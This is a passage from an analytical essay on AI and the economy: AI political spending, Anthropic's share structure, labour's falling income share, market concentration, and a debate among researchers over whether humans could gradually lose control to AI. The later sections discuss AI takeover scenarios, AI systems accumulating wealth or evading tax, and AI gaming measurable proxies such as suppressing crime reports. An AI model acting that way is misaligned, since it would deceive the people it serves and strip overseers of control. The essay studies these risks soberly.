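It isn't clear how much voters cared about AI, either. Hashim thinks it decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but people can say that about several issues at once. The local results are easier to interpret, as voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures across ten states.

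The cryptocurrency industry, whose methods the AI donors had copied, had a similar year. It took credit when Sherrod Brown lost his Ohio Senate seat in 2024, then spent $64 million to keep him from returning in 2026, but he won. A spokesman for Fairshake, the industry's main super PAC, told a newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t* (White, 2026) found that the figure included 74 races in which Fairshake's candidate was already the favourite. Fairshake won 10 of 18 competitive races, and about half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

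Political spending may buy influence even when it fails to win elections. White thinks much of the influence these groups have in Congress comes from members' fear of them, and a group can frighten politicians with money it never spends. Donors may also be buying goodwill. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found that AI money paid for one advertisement praising a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and another promoting a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Neither slogan is about AI, but both candidates might remember who helped them. Lobbying also continues after the election, and few voters follow it.

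Congress will soon provide a better test of the industry's influence than the election results. Hashim expects it to pass a law in early 2027 requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models, though President Trump would still have to sign it. If lobbyists quietly get the strict parts removed, the election results will have been a poor guide to that influence.

### Control without ownership at Anthropic

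If a few AI companies came to run much of the economy, whoever controlled them would have power even without influencing politicians. Those people might not own most of the shares. Anthropic completed its public offering on 20 November, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in total (Anthropic 2026). The buyers got a claim on the company's profits but almost no say in what it does.

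*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Anthropic divides votes among its shareholders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single special share that lets its trustees elect a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold another through their own company, and it carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Ordinary shareholders divide the remaining 49.9%, however many shares they have. Neither special share pays anything. Amazon, Google and other business partners hold a class of stock that earns the same as ordinary shares but has no vote unless the law requires one.

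Each co-founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Going by Lichtenberg's figures, the company has roughly 17 billion shares, so the seven together own about 10% of it. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company and the same 50.1% of the vote. But their special share follows the way the public votes if most of the founders can't agree, and it lapses once the number of founders in the holding company has stayed below three for 90 days.

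This complicates the economic argument about who would own the machines. A government could give every citizen ordinary shares in such a company, and they would all receive income from it while a handful of people kept control. However, if a trust with no financial stake held that control, it could put safety first when shareholders would not. The company would still face competitors, though, and Anthropic already had such a trust when it loosened its safety policy in February. Its trustees also don't answer to voters.

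Investors seem willing to accept such arrangements. In 2025, 41% of companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Technology companies with more than one class have also done better than comparable stocks in their first three years, so founders face little market pressure to share control.

### Railroads and the Gilded Age

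The economist Paul Krugman expects AI to strengthen the link between wealth and politics well before full automation. In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (2026), he argues that data centres use up investment that would otherwise have gone into houses and factories, which employ far more people for the same money. This would probably slow wage growth, not cause mass unemployment. Because a small class of very rich people owns so much of the capital, a fall in labour's share of income would increase their financial and political dominance.

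In *AI's railroad to corruption*, Zuckerman compares the AI boom with the building of the American railroads, on which the country spent 2.24% of GDP a year between 1870 and 1890. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that spending on American data centres will total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, or 3.63% of GDP a year. In the railroad era, which historians call the Gilded Age, railroads and heavy industry made a few men enormously rich. These men formed trusts, alliances that let them charge monopoly prices, and often bribed politicians to ignore this.

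The size of the investment is weak evidence by itself, since much of the AI figure is a forecast, and the country also built its interstate highways without creating a class of rich and powerful highway owners. Zuckerman's point about the cost of entry is stronger. A student could start Facebook in a dormitory, but training a leading AI model takes hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so only a few companies can compete. Zuckerman also notes that railroad owners could make land valuable or worthless by choosing where to lay the track. AI companies may gain a similar hidden influence over people's choices as more people use AI to find information.

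Reforms ended the worst abuses of the Gilded Age, but they took decades. Zuckerman credits the secret ballot, ballot initiatives and investigative journalism. Congress also began to regulate railroads in 1887, outlawed monopolistic trusts in 1890 and banned corporate donations to federal candidates in 1907. In 1913, constitutional amendments allowed a federal income tax and took the choice of senators away from state legislatures, which rich companies had found easy to influence. Much of the pressure for these reforms came from farmers and industrial workers. When coal miners went on strike in 1902, cities faced a winter without fuel, and President Theodore Roosevelt pushed the mine owners into arbitration.

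Americans still have most of these tools and can still use them, as the local votes against data centres show. But the miners got Roosevelt's attention because nobody else could dig the coal.

### Would money matter more without wages?

Wealth has a moderate influence on policy today. Affluent people and business groups probably have more influence than their numbers justify, mainly when they want to block something or when few voters are paying attention. They can't reliably buy a close election on an issue that voters care about. They also don't seem to be short of money. Together, AI super PACs spent less than 0.1% of what Anthropic raised by selling shares. This is a problem for Krugman's argument, because donors who already have more money than they can usefully spend on campaigns may not win more elections by getting richer.

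These findings are weak evidence about a world without wages. Middle-income and affluent Americans agree so often partly because most people in both groups live on their pay, so they want jobs and fear recessions. Owners of automated companies would share fewer of those interests with everyone else. If the two groups disagree on a tenth of proposals and the affluent win 53% of those disagreements, the middle loses on about 5% of all proposals. If they disagreed on half, the middle would lose on about 27% at the same win rate, and the affluent might also start winning more often.

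Much richer owners might also stop relying on campaign advertisements, which opponents can see and answer. They could instead buy news organisations or adjust the AI systems that voters ask for advice, and people outside the AI company might not notice the change.

The evidence could also overstate how much political power wealth will buy. Money seems to have the least influence when voters care a lot about an issue, and people who had lost their wages would probably care about AI far more than voters did in 2026, though they would also have lost their leverage as workers.

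## What do wages, jobs and the AI market show so far?

Most Americans still live on their wages, and employers still need their work. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about where AI is taking the economy, that should be starting to change. We would expect to see workers' share of national income falling and companies that use AI heavily hiring fewer people, especially juniors. We would also expect fewer students training for work that AI is becoming able to do, and profits concentrating in a small number of firms.

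American data, which are the most detailed, partly support all four predictions. But each trend has other possible causes, and some began long before AI could do office work. Wages are a poor test because in Korinek and Suh's model they can rise for years before they collapse.

### Workers' share of income

In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of American gross domestic income, everything that people and companies earn from production in the country. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that 2026 will probably be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees get less than half.

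The 49.6% and the 60% that Kulveit and colleagues give measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that labour's share fell by that much. The 49.6% leaves out the self-employed, so a plumber who owns a one-person business counts as having no pay. It is also a share of a total that includes depreciation, the value that machines and buildings lose each year as they wear out. For example, an economy might have a total income of 100, in which employees get 50, self-employed people earn 6 for their work, and depreciation is 16. Labour's share is then 50% if only employees count, 56% if the self-employed count too, and 67% if depreciation is also left out of the total.

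The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) publishes a measure that is better for comparisons over time. It covers only businesses and, as the World Socialist Web Site (2026) explains, assigns the self-employed a wage. According to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), this share stayed between about 60 and 65% from the Second World War until early this century. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026) gives 63.9% for the first quarter of 2000 and 52.8% for the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. That is a fall of about 11 percentage points.

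Most of the fall in workers' share of income happened before modern AI. A chart in Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, shows the share mostly between 54 and 57% since 2010, so between seven and ten of the 11 points were lost before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Economists have blamed weaker unions, factories moving abroad, an ageing workforce, the growth of dominant companies, and older kinds of automation.

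Other rich countries had the same computers and industrial robots as the United States, but Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, found that labour's share rose slightly on average across Japan and ten European countries between 1995 and 2021. American laws and markets probably explain part of the difference, which suggests that governments have some influence over the share.

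The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) shows labour's share falling by 1.8%, or about one percentage point, in the year to the second quarter, more than twice the average pace since 2000. AI may have contributed, but so did inflation. In that quarter, hourly pay lost buying power at an annual rate of 3.3%. Pay can lag behind prices because many workers negotiate it only once a year, while shops can raise prices overnight. If inflation is the main reason, labour's share should recover as pay catches up.

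### Why profits jumped

Much of what workers lost went to companies. EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026) reports that corporate earnings grew by 23% in the year to the third quarter, while the economy grew by 6% before adjusting for inflation. This implies that earnings rose from about 11.5% of GDP to 13.37% in a year.

This is what we would expect if the disempowerment argument were right, but the AI building boom could also raise profits without replacing any workers. Suppose a chip company sells a data-centre owner $10 billion of chips that cost $3 billion to make. The seller books a $7 billion profit immediately. The buyer spreads the cost over the five years the chips last, so its profit falls by $2 billion in the first year. If the chips earn nothing, the two companies together still report $5 billion more profit that year, but they lose $3 billion over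 the five years.

National profits therefore rise while companies are building data centres, before anybody knows whether the centres will pay for themselves. It isn't clear how much of the 23% comes from this effect. If much of it does, profits should fall back when the building slows, but if AI is saving companies money on wages, profits should stay high.

### How wages can rise while labour's share falls

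Wages can rise while labour's share falls, as long as output per worker grows fast enough. Autor and Kausik go further and argue that a falling share can itself raise wages. When a company hands some tasks to machines, labour's share goes down, but the workers who do the remaining tasks produce more. Which effect is larger depends on how much capital there is per worker. If the elasticity of substitution is 1, close to the 0.92 that they estimate for the United States, and if other technology stays the same, their formula simplifies to:

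w = s × k^(1 − s)

Here w is the wage, s is labour's share and k is capital per worker. If k is 10, cutting labour's share from 60% to 43% raises the wage from 1.51 to 1.60. The wage in this example peaks when the share is about 43%, and a further cut to 10% would halve it to 0.79. The same process can therefore raise wages for decades before it lowers them.

Using data from 1954 to 2019, Autor and Kausik estimate that each 1% fall in labour's share of income, say from 60% to 59.4%, raised the average American wage by about 2.4%. They attribute 16% of real wage growth in those years to the falling share. They conclude that in all 12 countries they studied, labour's share is still too high to maximise wages.

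I would be cautious about these estimates, which depend heavily on a choice of units.

 

The formula uses the logarithm of capital per hour of work. American capital comes to a few hundred dollars for each hour worked in a year, so the logarithm is positive if capital is measured in dollars but negative if it is measured in thousands of dollars. With the larger unit, the same method would probably show that a falling share lowers wages.

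Autor and Kausik also assume that companies compete. If labour's share falls because dominant companies charge more or pay less, they expect wages to fall too. The past year looks more like that case than like automation that raises wages. At their estimated rate, a 1.8% fall in labour's share would have raised real pay by about 4%, other things being equal. Instead, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that real hourly pay fell by 0.1%. However, a single year of high inflation can't refute an estimate based on 66 years of data.

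Autor and Kausik warn that even with rising wages, a fall in labor's share of income could threaten the stability of democratic governments if workers own little of the capital.

### Missing office jobs

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a November 2026 estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. The estimate comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that promotes retraining. Extending the trend to the present gave about 33.4 million jobs, but the actual number was about 31.9 million.

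About 700,000 of the missing jobs existed in April 2023 and have since disappeared. The other 800,000 would exist if employment had followed the trend, so that part of the estimate depends on the trend being right. If annual white-collar job growth would have been 0.2 percentage points lower after 2019 anyway, the estimate of missing jobs would fall by nearly half a million.

The researchers themselves name higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree as rival explanations. The timing supports both. Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) dates the decline in finance, information and professional services to late 2022. Interest rates had been rising since that spring, and the chatbots of the time could do very little office work unsupervised, so AI can hardly have started the decline.

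AI better explains why the decline has lasted. Companies that hired too many people in 2021 have had years to correct the mistake. A general slowdown doesn't fit well either, because the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs after April 2023. High interest rates might still be holding back office employers more than others, and if so, hiring should pick up after rates fall. If AI is the cause, the gap should keep growing, especially in the jobs that AI does best.

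The figures on junior jobs come closest to such a test. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8% below its average since 2021. Across the whole economy, it hardly changed. This difference fits the disempowerment argument, but it is small. If 20 in every 100 advertisements in an industry are normally for beginners, an 8% drop leaves more than 18. Some of the industries that use AI most, such as software, also hired heavily in 2021, so it is hard to separate the effect of AI from the effect of that earlier hiring.

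Layoffs remain rare. The researchers found that most of the missing workers had never been hired. International Business Times reported in early December that weekly claims for unemployment benefit were at their lowest in decades. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in November that AI had displaced relatively few workers so far and that there was some evidence of it adding jobs. But he saw signs that it was replacing younger and less experienced workers in some sectors.

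A decline of this kind would weaken workers slowly. People with jobs can still threaten to quit or strike, although they may be less willing to quit if few other companies are hiring. Most of the harm falls on people in their early twenties who have no job and so can't make these threats. They also don't appear in the layoff figures.

### Fewer computer science students

Concern about AI taking jobs seems to be putting students off computer science. Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026) reports that the number of undergraduates in computer and information science fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, bringing the two-year fall to 18%. Graduate programmes lost 27% of their students over the same two years.

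Kulveit and colleagues predicted that people would stop investing in skills that machines were about to master, and computer programming is the obvious place for this to begin. But total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly, so most students who avoided computer science seem to have chosen another subject, a reasonable response when an industry stops hiring. Computer science enrolment also slumped after the dot-com crash of 2000 and later recovered. Graduate programmes depend heavily on foreign students, so visa rules may explain part of their larger fall.

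Employers also still ask for degrees. Indeed Hiring Lab's *Where Do College Degrees Still Matter in a “Skills-First” Job Market?* (2026) found that 19.3% of American jobs required at least a bachelor's degree in November 2025, up from 16.6% two years earlier. A change in the mix of jobs on offer could explain some of that rise.

The evidence for the prediction would be stronger if enrolment fell across many professions at once, or if employers cut training for juniors even in fields where experienced people were scarce. The effects of the present fall will take time to appear, because students who didn't start a computer science degree in 2026 would have graduated in about 2030. If companies still want programmers then, the shortage should raise programmers' pay and attract more students.

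### Growth and productivity

Output per hour is not growing unusually fast, though it should be if AI were already doing a large part of the country's work. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, it was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, an increase at the low end of the past two years' range. The increase was 2.2% in the second quarter and, by an early estimate, 2.9% in the first. The job site Indeed's Hiring Lab (2026) attributes the recent growth to recovery from a slump that followed the hiring surge of 2022. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, argues in Roytburg (2026), *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, that the gains so far predate AI.

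These figures can't show whether AI took the missing office jobs, though. The United States has roughly 160 million workers, so if AI took all 1.5 million jobs and output stayed the same, the country would be using about 0.9% less labour to produce it. Spread over three and a half years, that would add less than 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, too little to stand out from the usual ups and downs. AI could therefore be closing off a profession to newcomers while the national figures look normal.

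The investment boom has also added less to growth than its size suggests. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or roughly $100 billion a year. Most of the money goes on imports, which don't count towards American output. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $70 million on foreign equipment, GDP rises by only $30 million. Furman puts the total at about 0.6% when he includes extra spending by people whose shares have gone up. He calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

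### Is AI a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly is a market that one company can supply more cheaply than two or more could. Water pipes are a standard example, because a second set under the same street would double the cost without delivering any more water. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) argues that the most capable AI models tend towards natural monopoly, because training a model is very expensive and answering each additional question then costs almost nothing.

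Suppose training costs $5 billion and running the model for every customer in the country costs $1 billion. One company can serve the market for $6 billion, while two companies that each trained a model would spend $11 billion between them. If they sold the same product, they would cut prices until neither could recover its training costs. One would eventually leave the market, and the survivor could then raise its prices. A company with more users might also collect more data, build a better model and attract still more users.

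The scale of the largest companies' investments makes this plausible. Van Nieuwerburgh forecasts $10.3 trillion of investment in American data centres by 2032, or well over $1 trillion a year, and very few companies could pay for even a small part of that.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, accept that only three or four companies make the very best models, but argue that their lead doesn't last. Matching the best model six months later is cheap, even though building it first is extremely expensive. One reason is that each improvement takes many times more computing than the one before. If every step takes ten times as much, a rival that spends a tenth as much as the leader is only one step behind. Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, so the rival can soon afford to match the leader's current model.

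They also doubt that having more users still gives a company much advantage. Developers now improve models largely by having them practise on problems with checkable answers, such as programming tasks. This depends more on engineers who can build good practice problems than on a large collection of users' conversations.

Recent evidence supports them on the speed of imitation. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculates that in early December the best model anyone could download and run was about three months behind the best closed one. The research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months for cybersecurity. Customers who can do without the best model pay much less. On Amazon's own coding test, its new downloadable model, Ergo, passed 65% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, but Ergo cost a tenth as much.

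A three-month lead can still be worth a lot. A solicitor can wait that long for a better drafting tool, but an investment fund may lose money every day it trades against rivals with a newer model. The faster AI improves, the more such a lead is worth. Also, downloadable models exist only because their developers choose to release them, and a company that caught up with the leaders might choose not to.

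Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave out the markets for chips and cloud computing, where competition is weaker. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) describes parts of the AI supply chain as monopolies or markets with only a few sellers. LPE Project's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* points out that a cloud company with its own AI models could favour them over the models of competitors that rent its computers. If models become cheap and interchangeable, profits may move to whoever owns the chips and data centres. Even there, a monopoly may not last, since Google's AI chips now compete with Nvidia's.

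Barr sees two possible futures. In one, competition makes AI "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", small businesses get access to skills they could not afford before, and the gains spread widely. In the other, a few companies win and their owners take most of the gains. The evidence on AI models fits the first future more closely.

But cheap AI doesn't protect workers. A company will replace a clerk sooner if the software costs £500 a year than if a monopolist charges £20,000. Competition among AI developers could therefore speed up the fall in labour's share while keeping the developers from getting rich. The savings would go to the companies that use AI, or to their customers through lower prices. The more of the savings customers got, the weaker the case for claim A would be. Whatever companies kept would go mostly to the small minority who own most shares, even if the profits were spread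 over thousands of firms.

AI companies could be powerful even if their profits were low. Goldstein and Salib describe a possible future in which these companies have huge revenues but very thin profit margins, and reduce wealth inequality, yet are still "immensely powerful".

### The predictions and the data

| Prediction | Observation | Best alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income falls | Down from 63.9% in early 2000 to 52.8% in mid-2026 among American businesses, and falling faster in the past year | Weaker unions, globalisation and dominant firms before 2022; inflation running ahead of pay since |
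| Companies hire fewer people, especially juniors | About 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the old trend; slightly fewer entry-level advertisements where AI use is widespread | High interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic |
| People invest less in skills | Computer science undergraduates down 18% in two years; total undergraduate enrolment up slightly | Students moving to other subjects during a hiring slump |
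| Profits collect in a few firms | Corporate earnings up 23% in a year; three or four companies make the best AI models, but downloadable rivals are about three months behind | The data-centre boom raises profits before its costs appear |
| Output per hour grows faster as AI replaces work | Up 2.1% in a year, with no clear acceleration | Recovery from the slump after 2022; any AI effect may still be too small to see |

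## Would all humans lose control, or only those who own little?

Companies have gained much of what American workers lost, and people own the companies. For claim B to be true, those owners would eventually have to lose control too.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, doubts that all humans would lose control unless the AI was misaligned. His notes, *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, led to a long argument between him and Jan Kulveit and two of Kulveit's co-authors on the original paper, the computer scientists David Krueger and David Duvenaud. Both sides think most people could lose their power, but they disagree about whether anybody would keep it.

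### Why owners might stay in charge

Davidson first argues that people would no longer earn wages, so all income would go to the owners of capital, who are human, unless AI systems earned wages instead. The owners wouldn't need business talent, because they could have AI invest for them, as venture capital funds invest for rich clients now.

Davidson doubts that AI systems would get rich even if the law let them earn wages. If an AI accountant earned $5 an hour and the computing cost $1, anyone could profit by running more copies. The number of copies would grow until pay fell to little more than $1, leaving the systems almost nothing to save. Governments could also tax their wages at more than 50% and give the money to people. Someone pointed out in reply that companies face competition too, yet some earn more than their costs, reinvest the difference and gain a lasting lead. An AI system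 might also avoid tax by passing off its own consumption as business investment. Davidson accepted that this could shift the economy towards what AI systems want.

Competition gives companies no obvious reason to let AI own anything. When Castle, the freight broker, dropped its human sign-off, it saved £5 a load, and its shareholders kept the money. A rival would be no faster if its software owned itself. This point is the strongest part of Davidson's case. Kulveit and colleagues explain why owners would stop supervising AI, but say much less about why they would stop receiving the profits.

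On culture, Davidson accepts that AI may produce most of what people read and watch, but expects people with money to decide what sells. Some products would exploit their users' weaknesses, as he thinks TikTok already does. He expects others to see those users doing badly and copy people who are flourishing instead. He doesn't consider this argument conclusive.

In politics, he asks how the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies could all lose power. They would have to compete so fiercely, or adopt such strange beliefs, that they gave it away while truthful AI advisers warned them not to. They would also deal with the same few rivals repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier because anyone who breaks a promise can expect the others to retaliate later.

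Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He made the guess in notes he calls "very rough", written after a couple of days with the paper. Even this ratio allows for a serious risk, since if the other outcomes had a 30% chance, this one would have a 3% chance. Krueger objected that a danger can deserve attention without being as likely as an AI takeover or a coup, and Davidson edited the notes to qualify the claim.

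He also thinks people can safely wait, because a gradual process would give them time to understand the problem and use AI to solve it. That depends on the process staying gradual and reversible, but Harrow's directors found they couldn't reverse it.

### Who would the AI be aligned with?

Kulveit's reply in the discussion of Davidson's notes depends largely on what "aligned" means. Kulveit thinks everybody could lose control even if all AI were aligned in the usual, narrow sense and handled conflicts between its developer's wishes tolerably well. Kulveit agrees that the danger depends on misalignment if "aligned" means that AI carries out what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection, but that standard is far more demanding.

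Much of the AI in government and business would serve institutions. A tax authority, for example, would want software that applies the tax code and protects revenue, whoever the minister is. Kulveit sees a dilemma for the American government. If its AI systems served it as an institution, officials would end up approving decisions that no human had really made. If the systems served the president personally, the country would become a dictatorship, which both officials and citizens would resist.

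Kulveit thinks leaders already serve their organisations about as much as they direct them. A chief executive who lost interest in growth would soon face a hostile board, and most chief executives come to believe in what the company needs. On this view, Davidson's few dozen powerful people have much less freedom than their titles suggest.

Davidson asks why those leaders wouldn't see the danger and change the systems' goals. He also asks why an AI system that served the state would ignore the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people.

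The dilemma leaves out a third possibility, that people control government systems together without any one person commanding them. A constitution can divide control so that the systems obey the president on some matters and the courts on others, and Congress can change their instructions by vote. Kulveit would be right about the state only if this joint power became useless in practice, perhaps because nobody understood the systems well enough to know what to change.

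### Kings and landowners

Kulveit and Duvenaud both use the example of kings, who kept their titles long after they lost their power. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that collected customs from about the 13th century. Medieval kings had a large say in the duties and could spend the money. Today's King has no real say in taxes or how they are spent, although the authority still collects them in his name. Shareholders might similarly still own companies on paper after losing any say in how they are run.

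One commenter objected that kings lost their power through violence and the fear of it. Charles I was executed and James II deposed after they defied Parliament. Taxes on the American colonies led to a revolution, and then the French executed Louis XVI. Later British monarchs gave up their remaining power peacefully, but they knew what had happened to the others. The equivalent for AI would be machines violently overthrowing a few governments and the rest then surrendering, which is much closer to an ordinary AI takeover.

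The same commenter gave more weight to another part of the story, in which most of the best writers were commoners and their work convinced some aristocrats that ordinary people should have more power. AI that wrote most of what people read might likewise persuade them to hand power to AI. But the French court put up with Voltaire partly because nobody on its own side was as witty. AI could write wittily for every side, so a group with 1% of the money might produce arguments for human control that were about as entertaining as everyone else's.

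Duvenaud gave another example in an interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded in August 2025. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the new entrepreneurs, yet it largely missed out on the new fortunes. Duvenaud believes aristocrats even became a little poorer in absolute terms.

There is good evidence that England's aristocrats became less wealthy relative to others. *The Breakdown of the English Society of Orders*, which compares individual fortunes before and after the Industrial Revolution, finds that noble and gentry titles explained significantly less of the variation in wealth afterwards. Surnames also explained less, and the change was larger in the parts of England that industry affected most. It is more doubtful that aristocrats became poorer in absolute terms. Growing towns kept up demand for the food grown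 on aristocratic land, and many families invested in mines and railways. In the middle of the nineteenth century, a few thousand families still owned more than half of Britain's cultivated land, and landowners dominated Parliament for most of that century.

The landowners declined without anyone confiscating their estates, which should worry anyone who expects today's shareholders to stay on top forever. But mill owners and merchants replaced them, as ministers and members of Parliament replaced kings. The winners were people who wanted wealth and office for themselves. An aligned AI system wouldn't, so neither example shows how all humans could lose control at once.

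### Could owners keep up with a new economy?

Beren Millidge's essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* criticises the belief that humans will stay in charge because they own the capital. On that view, humanity would be a rentier class, contributing little to an AI economy but receiving most of its output. Millidge grants that this could happen, and thinks it may be the closest thing to a good outcome from a purely human perspective.

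Kulveit cites the essay for the practical problem that investors can't easily buy a share of everything while technology is transforming the economy. Suppose a pension fund owns 1% of every listed company, and the companies are together worth 100. Ten years later they are worth 200, but new private companies are worth another 800. The fund's holding has doubled from 1 to 2, but its share of the total has dropped from 1% to 0.2%.

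Duvenaud added that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their AI advisers might be. The barriers were consumer protection laws and the burden of listing shares, not misaligned AI. Anthropic's public offering has since opened one of the three to ordinary investors, but the company was already worth about $1.4 trillion by then, and all the earlier growth had gone to people who could invest before the offering.

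But another commenter noticed that these rules keep out AI systems at least as firmly as they keep out people. Investors with access and AI advisers should keep pace with any AI system that has the same access. The gap would open between a few humans and everyone else, which is claim A. For claim B to follow, AI-run companies would have to keep the profits themselves, or their owners would have to lose any say in how the companies used the profits.

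Kulveit's other concern is that owners depend on the state to protect their property. Davidson replied that they already do. Duvenaud answered that people who lose their savings today can still work, whereas a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. If nobody could earn a wage, everyone would be in the pensioner's position. This gives ordinary savers good reason to worry, but it supports claim A more than claim B.

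Duvenaud told Wiblin that he had no "slam-dunk story" for how people would eventually lose even a small share of the economy. He expects a long comfortable period, then trouble once the machine economy has doubled so many times that land or energy becomes scarce. A family on an acre of land might then look "criminally decadent" to a government that could use the same resources to run millions of digital minds.

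Scarcity alone would not push owners off their land. If someone owned a fixed fraction of the machine economy, their income would rise with the price of land, so they could keep paying for it, but people living on a fixed payment could not. Owners would lose their land too only if the government turned against them, so the argument that they would lose it depends more on politics and culture than on prices.

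### Would self-interest be enough to keep control?

In comments on the original paper, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, went further than Davidson, who expects the most powerful people to cooperate. Greenblatt thinks that if AI is aligned, they mostly wouldn't need to, because each of them wants to keep their own power. For example, before agreeing to let AI run a company in a new way, a director could ask an AI adviser whether the change would leave the board powerless, and vote against it if so. Some people would never ask, and others would fall for a rival's lies, but all humans would lose control only if the people at the top made these mistakes too.

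Krueger thinks organisations this cautious would be too slow to survive. If AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, an organisation that waits hours or weeks for its people to make an informed decision will lose to one that doesn't. Krueger imagines two competing teams of humans and AI. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B gives the same instruction but adds that its humans must stay in charge. Only the more powerful team survives. Krueger predicts it will be Team A, whose humans will no longer be in charge.

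Greenblatt questioned why only one team could survive, and why team B's condition would put it at much of a disadvantage. If team B's AI is truly aligned, it can do everything team A's does during the contest and let its humans decide later what to do with the winnings. It would also have to keep them alive, but feeding everyone on Earth costs only about 1% of world output today and would cost a smaller fraction in a much larger economy. Team B should therefore win almost half the time.

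Team B's chances are worse if nobody has solved alignment. In Greenblatt's example, team B starts between three months behind and three months ahead, with every position equally likely. It then spends a month on safety, so it stays in front only if it began more than a month ahead, which happens a third of the time. If that month's work has an even chance of making its AI safe, team B wins with its humans in charge a sixth of the time. Greenblatt calls this a failure to align AI and doesn't think it fits the gradual process in the paper.

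Greenblatt expects safety to be mostly a one-time cost, but Krueger expects the cost to be ongoing, because people would need strong evidence that each new system was safe and such evidence is expensive. Suppose two companies start out equal and one spends 10% of its resources, once, on keeping humans in control. Its share of their combined resources drops from 50% to 47% and stays there. But if keeping humans in control means it grows by 25% a year while the other company grows by 30%, its share drops to 12% after 50 years and 2% after 100.

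This is probably the most important factual disagreement in the debate, and people could start to test it now. Krueger's view gains support if companies that check their AI agents' work fall further behind careless rivals with each new generation of models, while Greenblatt's gains support if checking becomes less of a burden as the models improve.

Krueger also thinks that some people would give up control knowingly. A billionaire might accept a hundred years of wealth and power, after which the AI could use the estate for its own goals. The more people accepted such terms, the harder competing would become for anyone who refused them. Davidson objected that this scenario requires misaligned AI, since the billionaire could otherwise leave the estate to a system that would keep respecting the billionaire's wishes. Krueger disagreed, saying that reality can force people to choose between short-term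 and long-term goals. Davidson seems to be right about this example, because the billionaire would not have to choose if an equally capable system would carry out those wishes.

The critics have a better case on cooperation. Even if every leader would gain from an agreement to slow down, they would have to agree on how to share the gains, and no division is obviously fair. In another reply, a critic asked why truthful AI advisers would make so much difference when today's leaders regularly appoint bad advisers and listen to them. Davidson thinks the advice is more likely to work if people are about to die than if they are heading for a future much worse than they could have had.

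Greenblatt doesn't think the typical person should find the argument comforting, and considers it quite plausible that conflict during a period of very rapid AI progress could kill more than half of all people, though some humans would still be in control afterwards.

### Going out with a whimper

In 2019, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described an older version of the gradual story, which he called "going out with a whimper". *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* summarises the mechanism. People find measurable goals easier to pursue than unmeasurable ones, and the gap is much larger for machine learning. As AI becomes more powerful, it pushes those measures far past the point where they match what people want.

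A police force that wants less crime might train AI to reduce the number of reported crimes, and the AI might do this by discouraging victims from reporting them. Another of Christiano's examples applies directly to Davidson's argument, which treats capital income as a source of power. AI might increase an investor's wealth on paper without increasing the resources the investor can actually control, so owners' capital income might not give them power.

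On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained why people might be unable to undo this. They would have built a collective system much more powerful than themselves, and almost everyone "doing anything in the world", by then mostly machines, would oppose going back.

In Christiano's scenario, people fail to solve intent alignment, the problem of getting AI to try to do what its operators want. The scenario doesn't contradict Davidson, then, because he regards AI that neither seeks power nor reliably serves people as a separate danger that deserves some consideration.

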